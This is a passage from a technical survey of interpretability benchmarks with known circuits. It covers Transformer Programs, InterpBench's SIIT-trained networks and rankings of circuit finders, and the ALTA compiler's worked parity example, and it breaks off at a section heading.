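The sum makes the encoding easy to describe, but ordinary tools aren't designed for a head that works this way. A standard head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads, so its output can't exceed the largest of them. In a counting head, each row of the attention pattern sums to the number of matches, and the output grows with that number. A tool that treats attention weights as shares of a whole, or rescales them to sum to 1, would erase the count. That failure would be little evidence of how the tool performs on language models.

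Friedman and colleagues point out that a standard transformer can reproduce a numerical head with an attention head followed by an MLP layer, using BOS as Tracr does. A tester who wants standard attention could convert the network this way, but would then have to revise the answer key, because one component in the Python code becomes two in the network and the residual stream gains a reciprocal that isn't in the code.

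Hard attention also causes trouble for gradient-based tools. A tiny change in a query or key usually doesn't change which position is attended to, so these tools will detect no influence there, much as they detect none inside Tracr's buckets. Like Tracr's networks, Transformer Programs have no layer normalization and no superposition. Their algorithms are more realistic than Tracr's because gradient descent found them, but their activations look no more like a language model's than Tracr's do.

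### Results on the RASP tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven tasks from the original RASP paper. Sequences had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The bracket tasks, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, use one and two types of bracket respectively, and the network labels each position by whether the string so far is balanced, still completable or invalid. In Most-Freq, the network lists the distinct tokens from most to least common. For each task they generated 20,000 examples, tried several network sizes with five random starts each, and chose the network that did best on validation data. They also ran the search without numerical variables.

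| Task | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without numerical variables (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 83.20 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Most-Freq | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 99.17 |

Five of the seven programs exceed 99% accuracy. Accuracy is measured per token, so an eight-token answer with one mistake still scores 87.5%. The counting heads matter for the three tasks based on frequencies and make almost no difference to the rest. That is surprising for the bracket tasks, because the natural way to check brackets is to count the unclosed ones. With 16 tokens or fewer, the networks evidently use another method. A tester who wants a network that stores a count needs to check the extracted code, because training on a task that seems to require counting may not produce one.

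When Friedman and colleagues doubled the vocabulary size and maximum length to 16, accuracy fell for standard transformers and fell much more for Transformer Programs. The gap between them was over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Standard transformers did better on most tasks at every size, but not on the histogram tasks, where the built-in counting head probably gives Transformer Programs an advantage.

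The cause seems to be the training more than the constraints, because hand-written Transformer Programs can solve many of these tasks perfectly. Reversing a sequence takes only two heads and an MLP. The first head copies the position of the end-of-sequence token, which gives the length. The MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. With a vocabulary size and sequence length of 16, three training runs of this architecture from random weights reached only 23–24%.

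Friedman and colleagues then set some components to the known solution by hand and let training find the rest. With all the gates and predicate matrices in place, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%, so training had little trouble with the subtraction table. Accuracy fell to 14–20% when only the second head's gates were left random, and to 19–40% when only its predicate matrix was. With only the first head's predicate matrix random, the runs scored 99.1%, 83.9% and 78.2%, about as well as with everything in place. Their conclusion that a single random component in either attention layer is enough to make training fail is therefore a little too strong, but attention does appear to be the main obstacle. The experiment also suggests that testers could set the main steps of an algorithm by hand and let training fill in the details.

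### A sorting program made of heuristics

Tracr's `sort_unique` works by counting smaller tokens, which is awkward in a Transformer Program. A numerical head can count only one key value per query value, so with eight different values, counting everything smaller would take up to seven heads, and the program would then have to add up their results. Friedman and colleagues tried predicate matrices with several ones per row, which gave similar accuracy but made the programs harder to understand.

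They examined a sorting network with two layers and four heads per layer, which was over 99% accurate. It became about 300 lines of Python, not including the classifier weights, and it doesn't sort by counting smaller tokens. One first-layer head has this rule:

- At output positions 1 and 2, select a 1 in the input.
- At positions 3 to 6, select a 4.

If the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score for outputting 1 at positions 1 and 2. If it finds a 4, the classifier raises the score for outputting 4 at the later positions. These rules are statistical and rely on small numbers usually belonging near the beginning of a sorted list. No single rule can sort the list, but the classifier reaches the right answer by adding up the scores from many of them. Another circuit in the program, with a head in each layer, passes information about tokens near the start to later positions, and information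 about later tokens to positions near the start.

The best-performing sort program was even longer, at 635 lines after automatic pruning. Across the seven tasks, the pruned programs ranged from 160 lines for the histogram to 892 for Dyck-1. Friedman and colleagues concede that on complex tasks a program is better understood as a collection of readable functions than as one readable algorithm. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues found the logic of the 300-line sort program hard to follow, which they attribute partly to their inexperience with RASP. They also reached 100% on sorting with a single layer, so a network's size is a poor guide to how many layers the task needs. Later work still aimed for legible code, including *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts programs from a network called the Discrete Transformer.

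Unlike Tracr's sorting network, which has one algorithm with a clear intermediate variable, the learned one has overlapping heuristics. This makes it useful for testing interpretability tools, because many circuits that researchers find in language models are similar, but it also makes the tools' results harder to check. A tester can check a claim about any single head against the code, but a claim about the whole network, such as "it sorts by comparing neighbours", is much harder to check. The code and weights provide a complete ground truth, but someone still has to turn 300 lines and a table of weights into a usable answer key.

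### Results on language tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs to find names of people, organisations and places in Reuters news articles. A one-hot vector for each of 10,000 words would be unwieldy, so they gave every word several learned categorical variables. The best network used four variables with 32 values each. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. The standard transformer was small, had no pretraining beyond its initial word vectors, and beat the word-by-word baseline by only about four points, so the result doesn't show that the constraints improve language models in general.

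Transformer Programs and standard transformers also scored similarly on text classification. The Transformer Program scored 85.6% on sorting questions by topic, against 88.6% for the standard transformer, and was within a point of it on three other datasets. On two of those three, a method that ignores word order did about as well.

A tester can know exactly where the network stores a value of a learned word variable and how the network uses it, yet have no simple name for that value. For example, one value of one variable covers words such as "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". A head copies this variable from the preceding word, and the classifier raises the score for a place name when it finds this value, which works well after "at" and "In". An automatic labelling tool that called the value "prepositions" would be partly right, since the value also covers "Saturday" and "match".

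### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed the training, the categorical heads and the numerical heads. As the temperature falls during training, Gumbel-Softmax is gradually replaced with a version of sparsemax, a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For the earlier gate with scores of 1.0 and 0.7, softmax at a temperature of 0.3 still gives the weaker option 27%, while sparsemax gives it nothing. The formula in the main text shifts the blend towards sparsemax as described, but a fuller version in the appendix reverses the end values.

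The categorical heads gain a second attention pattern based on real-valued scores. A learned gate mixes the two patterns, depending on how far the categorical pattern is from a reference pattern that sharpens during training. Lai-Dang and colleagues say the extraction procedure stays essentially the same, and the code they print contains only ordinary predicate rules. They don't explain how this code reproduces a mixture of two patterns. If the trained network still mixes them when it runs, the Python only approximates the network, and the Transformer Program loses its main advantage as ground truth.

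Lai-Dang and colleagues objected that bounded, whole-number sums are too limiting. They add position encodings, some learned and some built from sine waves, to the values that a numerical head sums. If these encodings add 0.3 at position 2 and −0.1 at position 5, matches at those two positions sum to 2.2 instead of 2, and two matches elsewhere give a different sum. If the added amounts are small, the result resembles a layered encoding, with the count in the whole part and information about position in the fraction.

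This makes the network more expressive and probably a bit more realistic, but harder to write out as code. With eight positions, a head that had 9 possible outputs can now have up to 256, one for each set of matching positions. A lookup table over two such variables can grow from 81 entries to 65,536. Friedman and colleagues had warned that learnable numbers at the input might prevent MLPs from being decompiled by listing every case. The description of extraction in *Adaptive Transformer Programs* covers the other two changes but not this one.

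The reported gains are largest on the tasks based on frequencies. Accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81% on the double histogram and from 76.44% to 80.80% on Most-Freq. The other RASP results changed by no more than 0.25 points. The programs were also shorter. The Most-Freq program went from 1,334 lines to 894 and the question classification program from 5,520 to 827, where "lines" means active rules and operations. On named entity recognition, F1 was slightly lower than with the original method, 75.1 against 75.8.

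The gain on the double-histogram task depends on a weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% on it, above the new method's 91.81%. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples instead of 16,000, which may explain part of the difference.

The three changes were also tested separately on Most-Freq. Adding position encodings alone left accuracy practically unchanged, at 76.26%, and the new training schedule alone lowered it to 73.61%. Removing the position encodings from the full system lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, so the encodings seem to help only in combination with the other changes. Even the combined gain is uncertain, because in the 2026 audit, Lee and colleagues' own implementation of the adaptive method averaged 65% on this task, compared with 82% for ordinary Transformer Programs.

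## InterpBench in 2024: networks trained to follow Tracr circuits

Transformer Programs learn their algorithms but keep unusual activations. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead takes each algorithm from a human-written program compiled with Tracr and uses gradient descent to produce ordinary-looking weights that implement it.

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench because Tracr's networks are unrealistic. They argue that it isn't sensible to tune a circuit-finding tool on networks whose weights and activations are mostly zero and whose features are never in superposition. Tracr's own compression doesn't solve the problem, because components that were entirely zero stay in the network.

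### Training by swapping activations

The method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The high-level model is the Tracr network, whose algorithm is known, and the low-level model is a new transformer with random weights. Before training, the researcher decides which component of the new transformer will correspond to each component of the Tracr network.

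An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces one component's output with what that component produces on another input, the source. For example, Tracr's `frac_prevs` program computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, so its network normally outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 on the base "xax". If the output of the MLP that computes `is_x` is replaced with its output on the source "aaa", no token is marked as an "x" and the network outputs 0, 0, 0. The new transformer should also output 0, 0, 0 when the output of its corresponding MLP is replaced in the same way.

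IIT penalises any disagreement. With $\mathcal{M}^H$ for the Tracr network, $\mathcal{M}^L$ for the new one, $V$ for a component of the first and $\Pi(V)$ for its counterpart in the second, the loss is

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$. $\mathrm{Loss}$ is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones.

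### Why the first version was not enough

IIT never swaps components that have no counterpart in the Tracr network, and these can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit component outputs $3x$, the other two output $x$ and $2 - x$, and the network adds all three. It then gives the right answer for every $x$. With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 4$ as the source, the swaps turn out as follows:

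| Swapped component | Sum | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 5 |
| $3x$ (in the circuit) | 12 + 1 + 1 | 14 | 14 |
| $x$ (outside) | 3 + 4 + 1 | 8 | 5 |
| $2 - x$ (outside) | 3 + 1 − 2 | 2 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first two rows, so this network passes. But a circuit-finding tool that correctly reported all three components would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

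Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for the last two rows. It picks a component $U$ outside the circuit, swaps its output and requires the answer to stay at $y_b$, the correct output for the base:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, U)\big).$$

A third term trains the network to answer correctly with no swaps at all.

The strict version still lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant. In the example, the circuit component could output $3x$ while another component always outputs 2. Swapping in that other component's output from a different input changes nothing, because the output is always 2, but deleting it makes every answer wrong by 2.

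### The 86 networks

InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr circuits. GPT-4 wrote the RASP programs for 26 of these, and the other 59 programs come from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a collection of 121 RASP programs with their compiled models. Thurnherr and Scheurer also tried to have a language model write their programs, but only 49 of its attempts were correct, so they wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43.

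The last network performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers had manually identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on a simplified version of that circuit with three steps. The first step finds the duplicated name, the second passes it on, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. Each step corresponds to a whole layer.

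InterpBench also tests the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 itself, since earlier comparisons of circuit-finding tools had treated this circuit as the correct answer. On average, swapping a component inside the circuit had about three times the effect of swapping one outside it, but some outside components had a larger effect than some inside ones.

The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads can be outside the circuit. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each Tracr MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer. For `frac_prevs`, the first MLP carries `is_x` and one head in the second attention layer carries the fraction.

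Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the Tracr-based networks, having trained each one until it scored 100% on two measures using held-out inputs. The first is how often the trained network and the Tracr network agree after a swap inside the circuit, and the second is how often the trained network's answer stays the same after a swap outside it. Most of the networks added later score slightly below 100%. For example, the one that counts how often each token occurs scores 99.9% and 99.6%.

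These are strong results, but they come from sampled inputs, whereas Tracr's construction determines what the network does on every input. Swapping can also create combinations of activations that may never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, and that this can activate pathways that otherwise stay dormant. A network could therefore match the Tracr circuit perfectly under swaps and still compute its output differently without them.

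### How well the circuits hold up

Training never replaced a component's output with its average over the dataset, so doing this is a useful independent check. Replacing the output of any single component outside the circuit this way changed at most 9% of the answers in any of the 16 networks, and usually none. Replacing the output with zeros changed far more. In the network that subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing one component outside the circuit changed every answer. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Constant contributions like the 2 in the example would explain at least part of the difference between the two methods.

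A harder test averages all the outside components at once. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% in the 14 networks with categorical outputs. In the two with numerical outputs, it fell to 52.5% for the parentheses network and to zero for `frac_prevs`. This is partly because the scoring counts a numerical answer as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. But even with a tolerance of 0.1, `frac_prevs` got only 29% right. It got 84% right with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for a fraction between 0 and 1.

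Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the severity of the intervention, which can push activations far from normal. This explanation is reasonable, but averaging a component's output would change nothing if that output were constant. The components outside the circuit must therefore still vary between inputs or between positions, and the network's answer depends on them jointly. This is unfortunate for anyone studying numbers, because the clearest numerical examples in the benchmark have the least clean circuits.

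### How realistic the networks are

The weights look natural. Gupta and colleagues compared weight histograms for `frac_prevs` using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. However, a histogram ignores how the weights are arranged, so shuffling every entry of a matrix would destroy the computation but leave the histogram unchanged.

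The second comparison is more informative because it uses a real tool, the circuit finder ACDC. The researchers ran ACDC on Tracr, SIIT and ordinarily trained networks at a range of thresholds. Each time, they replaced the components that ACDC rejected with their average outputs and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracies was 0.80 for the SIIT networks and 0.57 for the Tracr networks. ACDC also tended to find the right circuit less reliably in SIIT networks than in Tracr networks, so the SIIT networks are probably a harder test.

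Networks trained with plain IIT correlated slightly better still, at 0.86. Strict training may make networks somewhat less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to draw conclusions from. Neither comparison tests for superposition.

### Ranking the circuit finders

Knowing the true circuit makes it possible to score tools directly. Gupta and colleagues compared five:

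- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can mask out. A second version, edgewise SP, masks connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients over several intermediate points, which makes the estimate less dependent on the slope at any one of them.

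Each tool was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The effect sizes below give the chance that ACDC's score on one network is higher than the other tool's score on another, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
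|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly outperforms component-level SP. This result is new, since the two performed about equally in earlier comparisons on a few hand-found and Tracr circuits. ACDC also outperforms edgewise SP by a statistically significant but very small margin, and it is statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG.

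The ranking may not carry over to other networks. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the SIIT networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% on both measures. Small gradients would put SP and EAP at a disadvantage, since both rely on them, while ACDC tests each connection by intervening. Tracr's buckets cause trouble for gradient-based tools for a similar reason. EAP's poor score may therefore partly reflect how these networks were trained, although researchers had already reported problems with EAP elsewhere.

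A tester can also see what kinds of mistakes a tool makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared a new method, CircuitLasso, with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main networks. For each tool, 72% to 81% of the errors were missed connections, and the rest were spurious ones. CircuitLasso added the fewest spurious connections, 0.44 per network compared with 0.54 for EAP-IG. But it missed 1.90 per network, while EAP-IG missed 1.65, so EAP-IG made slightly fewer errors in total.

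### What training leaves open about numbers

SIIT determines which component carries a variable, but not how the component encodes it. All the losses compare final outputs, and each swap replaces a component's entire output. If a head carries a count, the swap transfers it whether the head stores it as a scalar, a one-hot vector or a point on a curve, and the loss is the same as long as later components can decode it.

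The compiler's labels describe only the Tracr network, so even the quantity a trained component stores can differ from the program's variable. In the $3x + 2$ example, the circuit component could output $x$, $3x$ or $3x + 2$, if the rest of the network compensated. Tracr's counting head stores a count $w$ as $1/(1+w)$, but a trained head in its place could store $w$ itself, or represent it as a position on a twisting curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

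A tester knows the true count for every input and which component has to carry it. This is enough to catch a tool that identifies the wrong component or fails to detect the count in the right one, but not to check a claim about how the count is encoded, such as "the count is a scalar". For that, someone would first have to work out the encoding with other interpretability tools, and the reference answer would then depend on those tools.

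Training also doesn't constrain how each head works internally. A head can implement its part of the algorithm through which positions it attends to, what it copies from them, or both. Gupta and colleagues therefore merged queries, keys and values into whole heads before scoring the circuit discovery methods.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a later benchmark paper, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the RASP programs to write descriptions of 163 components in 84 of the networks, then graded AI agents' explanations against them. One agent correctly described the `frac_prevs` head as computing a running fraction, but lost a point for adding that it attends mainly to x's, on the grounds that the true pattern is uniform. The pattern is uniform in the program, but SIIT doesn't require the trained head to copy it. The agent may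 well have been wrong, but checking that requires the trained head's own attention weights.

### Several tasks in one network

Gupta and colleagues didn't test tools that recover features, such as sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into many separately meaningful directions. Each network performs a single small task and so has too few features to show superposition. They suggest training networks with many circuits, or applying SIIT to subspaces within a component's output. The second idea would address the encoding problem more directly, because the researcher would choose in advance where each variable goes in the activations.

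Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried the first idea in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. They designed circuits for four tasks, two on parentheses and two on repeated tokens, and trained several of them into one transformer. An extra token at the start of the input specifies the task. The circuits use separate attention heads but share MLPs, which should make single neurons more likely to serve unrelated purposes. One circuit checks parentheses by keeping a running total, adding 1 for "(" and subtracting 1 for ")", so it includes a numerical variable.

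They ran out of time before they could train any sparse autoencoders or check whether the neurons had mixed roles. They also foresaw that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, it would be hard to tell whether the autoencoder was bad or SIIT hadn't produced the intended computation.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso changed the training method, and the 69 networks added to InterpBench after its evaluation were trained with their version. The original strict loss swaps one outside component at a time, and they worried that the other outside components might learn to act as backups. The newer version swaps each outside component with 50% probability, so training also covers combinations. It also adds the three losses together and takes one step per batch, whereas the original took a separate step for each loss.

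### Criticism and later uses

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the 17 networks then public and found that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, including `frac_prevs` and the parentheses task with numerical outputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, describes InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Khan and colleagues' component counts support this. The average circuit has fewer than two components, and 120 of the 163 components are MLPs, which work on each position separately.

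Extending the benchmark has also been difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench, but only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. They wanted more networks so they could train a circuit finder on some and test it on others. On 16 held-out cases, the circuit finder's median AUROC was 0.946, about the same as the 0.950 of a method they fitted to each network separately. A tool trained this way could be learning patterns specific to SIIT networks, much as a decompiler can exploit Tracr's zeros, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting.

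Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used SIIT for a purpose that suits it well, because their work requires knowing only which algorithm each network follows. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting or comparing. They then used SIIT to train 100 transformers on each program, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All were at least 96% accurate.

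The test takes two networks with the same algorithm and a third network, and compares how similar the first network's activations are to those of the other two. Similarity is measured by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into another's. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the third network is as close as the second and 0 if it is always further away or always closer. Congruity between the sorting and the counting programs averaged 0.01, so networks with the same algorithm were almost always the closer pair. Among the four sorting programs it averaged 0.43, as one would expect if they share a large part of their computation.

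Sun and Toneva conclude that networks with the same algorithm have approximately equivalent activations, up to a linear map. The high scores for such networks are weak evidence for this, because if all three networks follow the same algorithm, neither pair should be closer than the other, and congruity should be near 1 whatever the encodings are. The low scores between different algorithms are more informative. They suggest that the encodings in SIIT networks are not entirely random, but they don't show whether a given network stores a count as a scalar or in some other form.

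Khan and colleagues tested agents in a rare comparison between these networks and a real language model. Each agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by intervening. On `frac_prevs`, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the first MLP's output differed greatly between "x" and other tokens but hardly varied among the others. Swapping the outputs confirmed that this MLP was the `is_x` detector. Across the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest both for describing components, where it was just ahead of Claude, and for identifying the overall task.

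Khan and colleagues then gave three of the agents a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated 8 of Claude's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. It had explained InterpBench circuits best but was by far the worst on the language model, although ten components are too few for a firm ranking.

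## ALTA in October 2024: rules, loops and bucketed numbers

InterpBench uses gradient descent to find the encodings, which makes the weights realistic but means a tester no longer knows how a network stores its numbers. ALTA, a language and compiler that Google DeepMind released in October 2024, instead calculates every weight from a program. Tracr does this too, but ALTA can fit much more complicated algorithms into networks of a reasonable size.

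Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) describe two main differences between ALTA (A Language for Transformer Analysis) and Tracr. ALTA programs can loop, and they express what an MLP layer computes as a list of rules, where Tracr uses lookup tables. The paper's analysis is mostly about which algorithms transformers can represent and learn.

### One layer, repeated

An ALTA program consists of a set of variables, a set of attention heads, and an MLP function that updates the variables at each position. Together they define a single layer, which the compiled network applies repeatedly with the same weights to run a loop. The network stops after a fixed number of layers or, if the program includes a halting condition, when a chosen variable shows that the computation has finished. A transformer that repeats one layer for as long as the input requires is called a Universal Transformer. The program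 can also be compiled to a standard transformer by fixing the number of layers and copying the weights into each one.

The main example computes parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The program has four variables:

| Variable | Possible values | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| `parity` | 0, 1 | the input bit |
| `done` | 0, 1 | 1 at position 0, 0 elsewhere |
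| `idx` | one per position | the position's own number |
| `idx_left` | one per position | the number of the position before (0 at position 0) |

Two attention heads use `idx_left` as the query and `idx` as the key, so each position attends to the one before it. One head copies that position's `parity` into a new variable, `parity_left`, and the other copies its `done` into `done_left`. The MLP function then does the following at every position:

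```
if done == 0 and done_left == 1:
    parity = parity XOR parity_left
    done = 1
```

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. On the input 1, 0, 1, the network finishes one position per layer:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0, not done | 1, not done |
| After layer 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1, not done |
| After layer 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

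The last position now holds the answer, 0, because the input contains two 1s. A string of $N$ bits takes $N-1$ layers.

This version needs two dimensions for every possible position, one for `idx` and one for `idx_left`. A second version drops both variables. Its heads attend directly to the position on the left, using a feature of some transformers that adds a bias for each relative distance. This version keeps only four binary variables in the residual stream, and the same weights work for strings of any length.

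ALTA also includes an interpreter, which runs a program symbolically, without weights. It can list the value of every variable at every position, before and after each attention and MLP step. A tester can therefore compare what a tool reports with the correct internal state for any input.

### Compiling the parity program by hand

The compiler turns the MLP function into transition rules. Each rule has one or more conditions, and if they all hold, the rule changes one variable. A variable keeps its value if no rule applies to it, and two rules may never apply to the same variable at once. The parity program has seven rules:

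| Rule | Conditions | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `parity` = 0, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `parity` becomes 1 | −3 |
| 2 | `parity` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `parity` becomes 0 | −3 |
| 3 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `done` becomes 1 | −1 |
| 4 | `parity_left` = 0 | `parity_left` becomes empty | 0 |
| 5 | `parity_left` = 1 | `parity_left` becomes empty | 0 |
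| 6 | `done_left` = 0 | `done_left` becomes empty | 0 |
| 7 | `done_left` = 1 | `done_left` becomes empty | 0 |

Rules 1 and 2 flip the parity when a 1 arrives from the left. A 0 leaves the parity unchanged, so the program needs no rule for it. Rules 4 to 7 clear the variables that the heads have written. Without these rules, the next layer's heads would add their new values to the old ones, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream.

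Each rule becomes one hidden unit of the MLP. Leaving out the position variables, which the rules ignore, the residual stream has eight dimensions, in this order: `parity` = 0, `parity` = 1, `parity_left` = 0, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done` = 1, `done_left` = 0, `done_left` = 1. The first matrix has one row per rule, with a 1 for each condition:

$$W^1 = \begin{bmatrix}
1&0&0&1&1&0&0&1\\
0&1&0&1&1&0&0&1\\
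0&0&0&0&1&0&0&1\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1
\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the residual stream counts how many of each rule's conditions hold. A rule with $N$ conditions has a bias of $1-N$, so the total is 1 if they all hold, 0 if one fails, and negative if more fail. The clipped ReLU, $\sigma(u) = \max(0, \min(1, u))$, turns negative totals into 0, so each hidden unit is 1 if its rule applies and 0 if it doesn't.

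The second matrix has one column per rule. The column contains −1 for the value the rule removes and 1 for the value it puts in its place. The clearing rules have only the −1:

$$W^2 = \begin{bmatrix}
-1&1&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&-1&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&-1&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&-1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&-1&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&-1
\end{bmatrix}$$

Take position 2 in the second layer of the example. After the attention step, `parity` is 1, `parity_left` is 1, `done` is 0 and `done_left` is 1, so the residual stream is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The numbers of conditions that hold for the seven rules are 3, 4, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Adding the biases gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so rules 2, 3, 5 and 7 apply. The second matrix then produces this update:

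| Dimension | Before | MLP output | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parity` = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `parity` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `done_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The parity is now 0, the position has finished, and the two variables from the heads are empty.

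This construction causes a new problem for gradient-based tools. A unit's total is exactly 1 when its rule applies and exactly 0 when a single condition fails. The clipped ReLU has corners at these two values, where its slope differs on either side. Lowering an active unit's total changes its output, but raising it has no effect. The gradient a tool reports therefore depends on how its software defines the slope at a corner, which has nothing to do with the algorithm.

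### Rules in place of lookup tables

The parity rules read four binary variables, which have 16 combinations of values, so replacing a full table with seven rules saves little. The saving grows quickly with more variables. If a network must recognise 1,000 five-letter words, with each letter in its own variable, a full table needs $26^5$ entries, or almost 12 million. Only 1,000 rules are needed if each one lists the letters of a word.

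The largest demonstration is a program for SCAN, a set of tasks that translate short commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The program first parses the command. It moves words one at a time onto a stack and replaces them with a grammar symbol whenever the top of the stack matches a grammar rule. For "jump twice" it takes four steps:

1. Move "jump" onto the stack.
2. Replace "jump" with the symbol NT.
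3. Move "twice" onto the stack.
4. Replace "NT twice" with a single NT.

The program records each replacement in a parse tree and later walks through the tree to write out the actions. The stack and the tree occupy extra "memory" tokens that Shaw and colleagues add to the input. Other variables are pointers that store the number of a position, such as the top of the stack or the next unread word.

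The variables in this program have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the program compiles to just 13 attention heads and an MLP with fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The longest examples need up to 512 layers, all with the same weights. The compiled network gets every example in the dataset right.

Comparing $10^{60}$ with 2,000 somewhat overstates Tracr's disadvantage, because nobody would write a Tracr program as one table over all its variables. A programmer would combine a few variables at a time, which requires more layers. But Tracr has no loops, so every parsing step would need its own layers and weights, and a parser of this size is hardly practical.

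The saving also depends on how the programmer writes the MLP function. ALTA accepts ordinary Python code, like the three lines for parity, but then finds the rules by running that code on every possible combination of values, which would take far too long for SCAN. The programmer can instead write code that generates the rules directly and includes only the variables that matter in each case. All the network sizes that Shaw and colleagues report come from programs written this way.

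Rules save less when most combinations matter. A program for adding two whole numbers works from right to left, one digit per layer. On 34 + 56, it adds 4 and 6, writes 0 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carry and writes 9. Different pairs of digits need different results, and the compiled network has 884 hidden units. The network gave the right answer on every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits. The program uses only categorical variables for the arithmetic, storing each digit as one of ten labels.

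### Three types of variable

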